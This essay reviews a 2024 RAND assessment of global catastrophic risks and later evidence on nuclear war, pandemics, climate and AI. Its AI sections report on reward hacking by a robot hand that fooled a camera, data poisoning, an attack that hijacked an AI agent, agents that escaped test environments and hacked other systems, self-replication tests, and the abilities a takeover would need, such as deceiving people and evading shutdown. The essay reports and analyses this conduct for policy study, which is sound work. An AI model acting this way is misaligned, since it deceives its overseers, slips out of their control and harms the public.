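A supereruption is much more likely than a large asteroid impact. It throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometers of material, 100 times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. The most recent one known from the rock record was in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago. Published estimates of the average gap between supereruptions range from 714,000 years down to 14,300, and they have become shorter as geologists have corrected for eroded or undiscovered deposits. RAND's team based its estimate of about 15,000 years on the two newest studies, one of rocks and one of sulfur in polar ice. The rock study's margin of error ran from 5,200 to 48,000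 years. A 15,000-year gap gives a 0.2 percent chance of a supereruption in 30 years, roughly 670 times the chance of a 3,000-meter asteroid impact.

The eruption would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometers, and ash would fall over a much larger area. An eruption in the central United States could wipe out perhaps 95 percent of the country's corn and soybean farming, which supplies about 30 percent of the world's total for each crop. But the main global danger is sulfur, which forms droplets high in the atmosphere that block sunlight for several years. The team estimated that the resulting hunger could kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, but it had low confidence in this range because few researchers have studied the question rigorously. Some published figures are rules of thumb about crop damage, or come from news sites quoting a scientist.

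The two natural hazards also call for different kinds of preparation. Space agencies can look for asteroids and, with enough warning, try to push them off course, but nobody has a credible way to stop a supereruption. Evacuation can protect people near a volcano, and saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives at Pinatubo, but it can't help people on other continents whose crops fail.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

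The pandemic team expected natural pandemics to become two to four times as frequent by 2100, as people move into animal habitats, travel more and change the climate. About a century separated the 1918 influenza from COVID-19. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 30 years is 26 percent. The chance rises to 45 percent if the gap shrinks to 50 years, and to 71 percent if it shrinks to 25. These figures are rough, since the starting rate comes from only two pandemics. The team also cited an estimate that an influenza pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 has less than a 0.02 percent chance in any year. That would make it rarer than once in 5,000 years, although one happened about a century ago.

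The 2024 federal assessment judged that an engineered pandemic was unlikely to be a greater risk than a natural one in the next decade, but that the two risks might become about equal over 30 years or by 2100. Its main reason was that scientists cannot yet reliably predict how a change to a virus's genes will affect its behavior. In one experiment, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, but the altered virus did not kill them. An attacker would also have to obtain, process and release the pathogen, and failure at any step could stop the attack. Even a successful release might not start a pandemic, because the virus would keep mutating as it spread.

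These are real obstacles, but one piece of evidence the team cited, a 2023 RAND study, is badly dated. The language model in that study made mistakes about which pathogen to choose and how to obtain it, and models have improved greatly since then.

The team also compared pandemic risks over time in a chart that hides the worst cases, because it combines likelihood and consequences into a single line for each type of pandemic. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates the team cited, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Ord's numbers are personal judgments, but they don't necessarily contradict the team's view, since natural pandemics could be far more common while engineered ones account for most of the danger of extinction.

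To show that a very bad pandemic would probably not threaten human existence, the team imagined one that infected a quarter of the world's population and killed a tenth of those infected, or 200 million people. The team chose those rates, so the total is not an upper limit on deaths from a pandemic. In another exercise, it applied the death rate from the early years of the sixth-century plague of Justinian to a world of 10 billion people and got 2 to 2.5 billion deaths. It warned that this was unrealistic because medicine and public health are far better now.

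### Nuclear war

The direct effects of nuclear weapons are well understood, because governments have studied them since the 1940s. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days or weeks, destroy governments and industry, and cause hundreds of trillions of dollars in damage. Billions more might die from its indirect effects. Scientists disagree most about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world.

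The nuclear team compared this smoke with the soot from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. It imagined 50 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, hitting every city with at least 10 million people. Under worst-case assumptions, the fires would put up to 165 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, compared with 750 million to 2,500 million tons from the asteroid. Attackers could reach that level only by burning every city of more than 1 million people under the same worst-case assumptions, a scenario the team considered implausible.

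The result depends heavily on what share of the smoke rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. The worst case assumes 80 to 100 percent, but with a lower published figure of 6 percent, the same attack would produce less than 10 million tons. Still, in several studies that assume very dark, fine soot, even a regional war between India and Pakistan could cause serious crop losses in many countries.

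Radioactive fallout could in principle kill nearly everyone, but only with more large bombs than have ever existed. The team used an older estimate that a ground explosion with a megaton of fission yield spreads lethal fallout over 2,500 square kilometers. At that rate, it would take about 60,000 such bombs to cover all the land on Earth. World stockpiles peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were much smaller than a megaton. The team concluded that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction unless someone builds and uses weapons for that purpose.

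The table at the front of the assessment omits that condition and lists human extinction as a possible result of severe ecological damage. Officials who read only the summary could easily be misled. The chapter's conclusion is more reliable, but it is little reassurance to civilian planners, because a war that killed billions and left scattered survivors would still be the kind of setback to civilization that concerned Congress.

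The team expected the risk to rise as China expanded its arsenal, Russia relied more on nuclear weapons and arms control weakened. It warned that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, might expire without a replacement. The treaty's final extension ran out on 4 February 2026.

### Is climate change a global catastrophe?

The climate team used UN estimates of how much the world will warm this century under current policies and commitments. The most likely outcome is warming of 2°C to 3°C, which has a 73 percent chance. There is a 19 percent chance of 3°C to 4°C and about a 1 percent chance of more than 4°C, at which point heat could make large regions uninhabitable unless people adapt. The team regarded 2°C of warming as catastrophic for some places but not for the world. It was inconsistent about when warming would reach 2°C to 3°C, giving 2100 in some passages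 and the middle of the century in another.

The team identified four ways the outcome of climate change could be much worse. Emissions could surge again, the climate could be more sensitive to them than scientists think, or ice sheets and ecosystems could break down at lower temperatures than expected. Several disasters could also combine, for example if drought caused food shortages that led to conflict. The team could not say how likely such chains of events are. Published estimates of the annual probability of crop failures in several major farming regions at once range from 0.25 percent to 50 percent, depending on the crop and region.

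Roger Pielke Jr., who writes The Honest Broker, praised the assessment and concluded from it that climate change is serious but not an existential risk. He also wrote that the assessment found the risks to be local and regional, not global, and worried that concern about the climate could overshadow other dangers.

Pielke is largely right about extinction. The climate team found no published study suggesting that a single event could kill a quarter of humanity, and no indirect way climate change could cause that many deaths. It thought that even the deaths accumulated over a century would fall short of that number. But the nuclear team also considered extinction unlikely, and the pandemic team found little precedent for it. Among the five threats other than AI, only a very large asteroid or comet could clearly cause human extinction.

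Pielke goes too far in claiming that the risks are not global. In support, Pielke quotes the team's statement that any one effect of climate change might not amount to a global catastrophe. In the same paragraph, the team adds that many climate disasters together could, either directly or by straining the natural systems that people depend on. The team later writes that cascading effects could pose a global catastrophic or even existential risk, and that nobody understands them well enough to be sure. In its summary, it rates the probability of a global threat to civilization or human existence as "low, but not zero".

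The choice of threshold also matters. At 529,000 deaths a year, climate change would kill 10 million people in about 19 years. The team's more cautious damage estimates, $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year by 2100, would add up to more than $10 trillion within three years. The 10-million-death definition seems meant for sudden events, but Willis and colleagues explicitly decided to count slow harms too. If slow harms count, climate change could well become a global catastrophe without killing anywhere near a quarter of humanity.

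The assessment reports the most pessimistic economic studies at some length, although Pielke also wrote that it largely rejects them. Most studies predict that warming will reduce world output by 1 to 2 percent in 2100, but some recent ones predict 10 to 20 percent, and a few predict more than 50 percent. The team said that the newer studies try to capture a wider range of effects, which is not a reason to dismiss them.

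### The evidence chart and the recommendations

Willis and colleagues used their judgment, rather than calculations, to place 13 examples of the threats on a chart. One axis shows how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global, and the other shows how good the evidence is. They split most of the threats into parts, which is the chart's most useful feature. For example, the chart shows a supervolcano's local effects separately from its effects on the global atmosphere, and natural pandemics separately from deliberate ones.

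The chart is meant to help governments choose how to manage each risk, and the assessment's five recommendations follow a similar logic. They call on the United States and other countries to:

- make comprehensive risk assessments part of how they manage these threats;
- expand and coordinate federally funded research, both to reduce uncertainty and to find better ways of managing the risks;
- develop plans and strategies where the assessments rest on adequate evidence;
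- expand international dialogue and cooperation;
- adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

The chart and the recommendations suggest a different approach for each quadrant. Emergency managers can write ordinary evacuation and relief plans when the evidence is good and the damage would be regional, as with a small asteroid. Governments need to plan together if the damage would be global, as with a large asteroid. A regional threat with poor evidence calls for research before detailed planning. For a global threat with poor evidence, such as an engineered pandemic, governments need research, international cooperation and flexible plans that would work in many situations.

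This is reasonable advice about what kind of work to do, but the chart cannot show which work is most urgent because it leaves out how likely each threat is. A large asteroid impact would have global effects, as would a nuclear war, but such an impact happens only about once every 10 million years, while a nuclear war could start at any time.

An official could also use the recommendation to plan where evidence is adequate as a reason to put off planning for the least understood threats, even though the Act requires a civilian-protection strategy without waiting for better evidence. The advice to adapt plans to lasting uncertainty is a partial safeguard.

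The assessment is of limited help to FEMA in writing such plans. Each chapter lists ways to make the threat less likely, interrupt it, reduce the harm and recover afterward, but the recovery entries give little detail. For a supereruption, they include "developing replacement resources to sustain populations", without amounts or costs. For climate change, the only recovery entry is to scale up existing response and recovery measures.

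The assessment's structure also makes planning harder. Willis and colleagues focused mainly on direct effects and examined the threats one at a time, although they named interactions between threats as one of four factors driving the risk. A supereruption, a large asteroid and a nuclear war could all cause hunger by blocking sunlight, so one food plan might work for all three. But the assessment discusses this danger in three chapters, each written by a different team.

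A disclaimer near the front of the assessment states that the results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. The department can therefore present the assessment as its answer to Congress without agreeing that, for example, the risk of nuclear war is rising.

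## What the government assessment said about AI, and the evidence since

Unlike the other five threats in the 2024 assessment, AI has no physical effect of its own and can do harm only through the people and machines that act on its output. Willis and colleagues therefore treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, and later evidence supports that view. They also found no compelling evidence that AI could take over the world within 30 years, but that judgment rested on limited research that is now badly out of date. They were wrong to mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because emergency managers can often prepare for the effects of a disaster without knowing what will cause it.

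### How AI could make other threats worse

The assessment's two-person AI team described two ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. People could use AI to help them cause one deliberately, or an AI system used for an important task could behave in ways its operators didn't intend.

Unintended behavior often begins in training. Developers reward an AI system for a measurable result that stands in for what they want, and the system may find a way to earn the reward without doing the job. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball while a person watched through a camera and judged its success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab and earned the same reward. Teaching AI to be honest is difficult for a similar reason. Evaluators can punish only the lies they notice, so training may produce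 a system that lies more skillfully.

AI systems can also fail when they receive inputs unlike their training data, and attackers can cause such failures. Researchers have made a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on it, and have corrupted other systems by tampering with only 0.1 percent of the training data. Errors can be hard to find because people cannot easily follow how a large model reaches its output. Even once an error is found, an ordinary software patch may not fix it, and retraining may only hide it.

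The team then applied these ideas to particular threats. In the simplest nuclear scenario, a badly designed AI system in nuclear command and control sets off a weapon that no human meant to use. The team thought this scenario the least likely. More plausibly, an AI system might report an attack that was not happening and lead a human to order retaliation. A government might also trust AI to find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and risk striking first.

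Since the assessment, *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) has called the use of AI in nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI. RAND researchers who studied how AI might start a major war concluded that bad advice from AI could lead leaders to miscalculate, but that deterrence, human oversight and crisis management made war unlikely to follow directly. These views are compatible, since an unlikely event can still be the most serious risk.

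The team's main example fits pandemics poorly. In a study published in 2022, researchers set an AI drug-discovery program to reward toxicity, and it suggested new molecules for chemical weapons. A nerve agent can kill many people, but it does not spread from one person to another. The team's more useful point was that knowing how to make a weapon is not enough, because someone still has to physically produce it.

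The team also expected AI to put infrastructure and the economy at risk. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in new trading software, and faster AI systems could cause larger losses before anyone could step in. Attackers could corrupt an AI system a utility uses to detect intruders. They could also send customers fake discount offers that push electricity use into peak hours and overload the grid. Fake images and videos could deepen political divisions and weaken trust in government.

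The team argued that whether such disruption becomes a global catastrophe depends on how weak and interconnected the affected systems are, rather than on revolutionary AI abilities. That should interest emergency planners, who can't control how AI develops but can help a hospital or water company cope with a failure.

This general view is still common among people who advise governments. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, also describes AI as worsening existing risks, including cyberattacks, manipulated information and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

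### The judgment about an AI takeover

Willis and colleagues considered an AI takeover separately. In the usual scenario, an AI system becomes far more capable than people, pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and gains too much power for anyone to stop it. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, but found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They also said it was unclear what such a system would do to cause a catastrophe, and dismissed the existing scenarios as philosophical thought exercises.

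The assessment cites weak evidence for the 30-year judgment. A footnote lists two works, one about whether AI could be conscious and one about whether apparent sudden jumps in AI ability come only from how researchers measure it. An AI system would not have to be conscious to take control, and abilities that grow smoothly can still grow a great deal in 30 years.

A lack of evidence for a danger is reassuring only if researchers have looked hard and would probably have found evidence if the danger were real. The team reported little empirical evidence about AI risk and little rigorous modeling. "No compelling evidence" therefore describes the state of research, and readers can infer little from it about how likely a takeover is. The team also called AI risk "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. It cited surveys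 in which AI researchers gave small but far from negligible chances of disaster. An official who remembers only the 30-year sentence could easily mistake it for a forecast that the risk is low.

The research was also becoming outdated before the assessment came out. RAND ran its database searches on 11 September 2023, about six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and one major database returned only 88 articles on AI. The team added a few later items, such as the October 2023 executive order on AI, but could not account for the AI systems that followed. This gap matters more for AI than for asteroids or volcanoes because AI changes much faster.

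### Why response and recovery do apply to AI

The assessment's options for preventing and disrupting AI risks include developing safe systems, pausing development until safety rules exist, keeping humans in charge of risky decisions, and being able to undo changes to a system. The team left the space for ways to reduce the effects blank. It marked response and recovery as not applicable because AI could lead to catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover seemed impractical.

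But people can know a lot about the effects of a disaster even if they know little about its cause. If a city loses electricity, its hospitals need generator fuel and its water company needs backup pumps, whether the cause was a criminal, an AI system or a solar storm. The assessment recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies for nuclear war and developing treatments faster for pandemics. If AI mainly makes wars and pandemics more likely, as the team believed, those measures apply to AI too. In the final chapter, Willis and colleagues wrote that civil defense, stronger government and a more resilient society would help with many, and possibly all, of the threats, and they did not exclude AI.

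Recovering from a disaster caused by AI would differ in some ways from recovering from an earthquake. An AI system that was still active might attack a network again after engineers restored it, or send the public false instructions that seemed to come from officials. Responders would need clean backups, ways to communicate without the affected network, and a way to confirm that an order is genuine.

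RAND has since studied how to respond if human oversight fails to restrain a general-purpose AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divided the response into detection, escalation and containment, and found gaps in all three. Governments and companies had no shared list of warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Containment might fail if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommended fast and flexible containment measures, reporting channels for company employees, and regular training exercises.

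Their work doesn't cover feeding or sheltering civilians, so it would not be enough for FEMA. But it shows that analysts can describe a response to an AI emergency in some detail. RAND has also written an exercise scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), by another RAND researcher, argues for putting resilience at the center of national AI strategy.

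"Not applicable" may be the right entry for a permanent takeover, after which nobody could organize a recovery. But the AI team used it for every AI risk, including the blackouts and epidemics described in its chapter.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone, a question the 2024 team had left open. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

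The team considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. This finding agrees with the nuclear chapter of the 2024 assessment.

The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the team could not rule out extinction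 in this scenario or determine whether it was likely.

The clearest threat came from industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons could make the planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help cause it. The factories making the gases would also have to escape international monitoring.

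In all three scenarios, AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

The study concluded that extinction would not happen by accident. But in Scientific American, Vermeer wrote that someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

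The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's test for an extinction threat was too strict. The group said that people who seize power rarely have to kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that gained control in a similar way would then have no time limit on its next steps. It could also hire or deceive people to do physical work, so it might not need the capable robots that RAND had in mind.

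The Rotterdam figures are weak evidence, because the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that was already winning and could have bombed more cities. But the group is right that taking control requires far less than killing everyone, and RAND's finding about extinction doesn't show that a takeover is equally difficult. The finding also leaves out most of what Congress asked about in the 2022 Act, because Vermeer's team deliberately ignored outcomes short of extinction, such as the collapse of society.

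The study weakens the 2024 complaint that nobody could say how a very capable AI system would cause a catastrophe. Governments can also watch for the four requirements it identified. But it gave no dates or probabilities, so it does not test the 30-year judgment.

### Tests of hacking and laboratory skills

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published evidence about AI hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Unlike in AISI's earlier tests, the designers had not planted a weakness for the model to find.

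Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only the goal of taking control of the computers in the company's research division. They formed and tested theories about the network's defenses, and built their own tools.

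AISI had made the task easier. It turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security staff watched the network or fought back. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

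The safeguards may also provide less protection than they seem to. Anyone can download and modify an "open-weight" model, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards on it. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's internal tests. A 2026 edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had narrowed, although AISI did not know whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability.

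These results strengthen the AI team's claim that malicious people could use AI to damage infrastructure. In 2024 the team described AI mostly as a source of information for attackers and a weak point they could exploit, whereas in Zero Energy the AI carried out the attack itself. But the models were following AISI's instructions, so the test does not show whether AI would attack anyone on its own. AISI also did not test the machinery that runs a power station, or measure how far a real failure would spread.

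The test is also a reason to update the assessment before its ten-year deadline. Engadget reports that the National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which would include what Willis and colleagues wrote about cyberattacks. The centre also advised organizations to be able to isolate and repair damaged systems while keeping critical services running. The 2024 assessment left out this kind of response and recovery.

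AISI has also tested the claim that knowledge is not enough to make a biological weapon. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's first trends report, from December 2025, found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI and the internet as with the internet alone. AI was also better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

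This weakens one of the main reassurances in the 2024 assessment. The AI team expected practical laboratory work to stop most would-be attackers, and AI now helps with that work too. An attacker would still face the other obstacles, and none of these tests shows that a novice could complete the whole process.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The 2024 team did not take a firm position on how quickly AI would improve. Some researchers expected shortages of data and computing power to slow it down, while others thought AI might speed up progress by improving itself. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

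After studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant.

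The estimate may exaggerate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

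The finding matters most for the 30-year judgment, because faster progress makes the 2023 literature an even poorer guide to what AI will be able to do by the 2050s. If the doubled pace continued, the ten years between federal assessments would bring as much progress as 20 years at the old rate. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. Nobody can extend a one-year trend across three decades, and faster progress does not by itself show that AI would escape control or do harm.

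### Agents that left their test environments

Some evidence about loss of control now comes from real events. According to a Reuters report from December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Indian Express links these and similar hacking incidents to the call by Anthropic's chief executive for AI companies to slow down.

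The incidents support the 2024 team's warning that AI can behave in unexpected ways that are hard to detect and correct, and they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a philosophical exercise. But taking over would require far more than getting out of a test environment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

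That report came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, and some of these abilities are improving quickly. In AISI's controlled tests, models' success rate on self-replication tasks, such as those needed to copy themselves across the internet, rose from under 5 percent to more than 60 percent in two years, Transformer reports. As of December 2025, AISI thought that models would probably fail at this in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any model had tried it spontaneously. The later incidents show that companies' containment can fail, but they don't show that an AI system could survive for long once people were trying to stop it.

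### How US agencies have dealt with AI

Much of the 2024 assessment's discussion of federal policy concerns President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required AI developers to share safety test results with the government. It also required DHS, the Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies to assess the dangers of AI in critical sectors. In 2024 the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction produced a report on how AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how to reduce that risk. President Trump revoked the order, one of the main safeguards in the assessment, in January 2025, a few months after the assessment was published.

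The Commerce Department continued to test models through what is now its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the center evaluates the company's models, under a voluntary agreement, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The center also looks for security flaws, and in 2025 its staff found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on a user's behalf. They combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using.

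In June 2026 another executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

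Early access could help the government discover a dangerous ability before criminals can use it. Thirty days is long enough for a test like Zero Energy, whose runs took hours or days, but probably too short for power companies and hospitals across the country to strengthen their defenses. A test before release also comes too late to prevent an accident during development, such as an agent escaping a company's test environment. It is also unclear how well any of these measures work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because the effectiveness of existing legal and policy measures was still uncertain.

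All of this work aims to prevent a catastrophe. It would be useful to FEMA too, since a test showing that AI can break into a certain kind of network also shows which services might fail. But the 2022 Act predates the Commerce Department's center and doesn't provide a way for the center's results to reach the people who write the civilian-protection strategy.

### Do extreme scenarios distract from present harms?

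Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harm AI is already doing. The 2024 assessment gives several examples, including biased software in the criminal justice system and facial analysis programs that misclassified up to 35.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. The people affected can be identified, and governments have much better evidence about these problems than about an AI takeover.

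Vermeer replied in Scientific American that the same responsible development can reduce both kinds of harm, so AI safety research is worth funding even if extinction is impossible. This is convincing for hacking, since a hospital that can survive an attack by criminals using AI is also better prepared for an AI system acting on its own. It is less convincing for biased software, because correcting a facial analysis program would do nothing to stop an engineered pandemic. Agencies with small budgets would still have to choose which harms to work on. Vermeer also opposed halting AI development as a precaution, because people care about the benefits it is likely to bring. Willis and colleagues had listed a pause among the options.

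Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the 2024 assessment, questions the division between present harms and catastrophe. At a RAND event, he described the main danger as "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time" and weaken the institutions that people rely on. Such a decline could count as a global catastrophe under the assessment's broad definition of harm, which includes the loss of human capabilities. But it would be very hard to address in a civilian-protection strategy, because there would be no clear point at which a governor could ask for help or a president could declare a disaster.

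## Expert forecasts and the dispute over giving probabilities

The 2022 Act requires expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, but RAND's 2024 assessment contains no such total. It reports how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, quotes other people's estimates for nuclear war and AI, and explains why probabilities were not its main product. Many experts have given numbers, but their answers often differ tenfold or even a hundredfold. Such estimates are too rough to rank the threats precisely, but they can still be enough to decide on some measures, mainly those that are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent.

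### Why RAND avoided probabilities

Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, the evidence is thin, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand how extreme climate change would unfold. Second, they expected structured elicitation to fall short. Researchers often use this method when evidence is lacking, questioning experts by a fixed procedure and combining the answers. Willis and colleagues said they would have low confidence in probabilities "derived from any source for the foreseeable future".

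They also argued that the six threats come from processes too different to compare on one scale. Geologists can count the deposits of past supereruptions, but the chance of nuclear war depends on what a few leaders decide and can change within a week. A table of probabilities would suggest that both estimates rest on the same kind of evidence.

The assessment instead describes how each disaster would unfold, which climate researchers call a storyline approach. For a supereruption, the storyline runs from sulfur in the upper atmosphere to failed harvests and hunger. Analysts can identify which links they understand well and where intervention is possible. Planners can also stress-test a response by asking, for example, whether a food reserve would last if the cooling continued for three years rather than one, then revise and retest the plan if it would not.

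This suits FEMA fairly well, since a relief plan has to work after a disaster however unlikely the disaster was. It is much less useful to an official who must divide a budget between food reserves and asteroid telescopes. The reasons also apply to some threats more than others. The assessment is most exact about asteroids and supervolcanoes, which add least to the total risk. In their final chapter, Willis and colleagues wrote that the evidence on these two threats was good enough to show that they are very unlikely to cause a global disaster, while deep uncertainty prevented a reliable estimate for the other four.

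### Working out a 30-year total

The table compares the assessment's rates for natural hazards with two of the estimates it quotes for nuclear war. It calculates cumulative risk as P = 1 − (1 − p)^30, where p is the chance in one year and P is the chance over 30 years.

| Event | Chance per year | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 meters wide | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 meters wide | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% |
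| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war, if the chance is 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| Nuclear war, if the chance is 80% a century | 1.6 in 100 | 38% |

The last row converts an 80 percent chance of war in a century to a 30-year figure. The chance of avoiding war for the century is 20 percent. At a constant rate, the chance of avoiding it for 30 years is 0.2^0.3, or about 62 percent, which leaves a 38 percent chance of war. At the other extreme, some of the estimates that Willis and colleagues collected were "negligible".

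The smallest asteroid would devastate only a city, so it does not belong in a total for global catastrophe. The combined risk from the larger asteroid and the supereruption is about 0.23 percent. Adding nuclear war leaves the total at 0.23 percent if the risk of nuclear war is negligible, but raises it to 38.4 percent, more than 160 times as high, if that risk is 38 percent.

A more reliable total requires learning more about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where the evidence is weakest. Better geology would hardly improve it. The margin of error in the rock study behind the supereruption rate allows anything from 0.06 to 0.6 percent over 30 years, and even the top of that range would add only about half a percentage point to the total. Better asteroid surveys would also make little difference to the total, though they are worth having for other reasons.

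The formula accounts for chance (aleatory uncertainty) but not for lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Both kinds matter for supereruptions, while the main problem for nuclear war is that nobody knows p or whether it stays constant from year to year.

An analyst can include her uncertainty about the risk in the calculation. Suppose she thinks the risk of nuclear war over a century is equally likely to be zero or 80 percent. Over 30 years, those risks are 0 and 38 percent, so her estimate is their average, 19 percent. That number fairly summarizes her beliefs but hides how different the two possibilities are. A report to Congress should show the range as well as the average.

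### How likely is nuclear war?

The estimate of 1 percent a year comes from the mathematician Martin Hellman, who used methods that engineers apply to failures in complex systems. He was sure only of the number's rough size and gave a range of 0.3 to 3 percent a year. That amounts to a 9 to 60 percent chance over 30 years.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together specialists in the various threats and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants made forecasts, tried to change one another's minds and then revised their answers. The institute counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The assessment prints these results for nuclear war:

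| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% |
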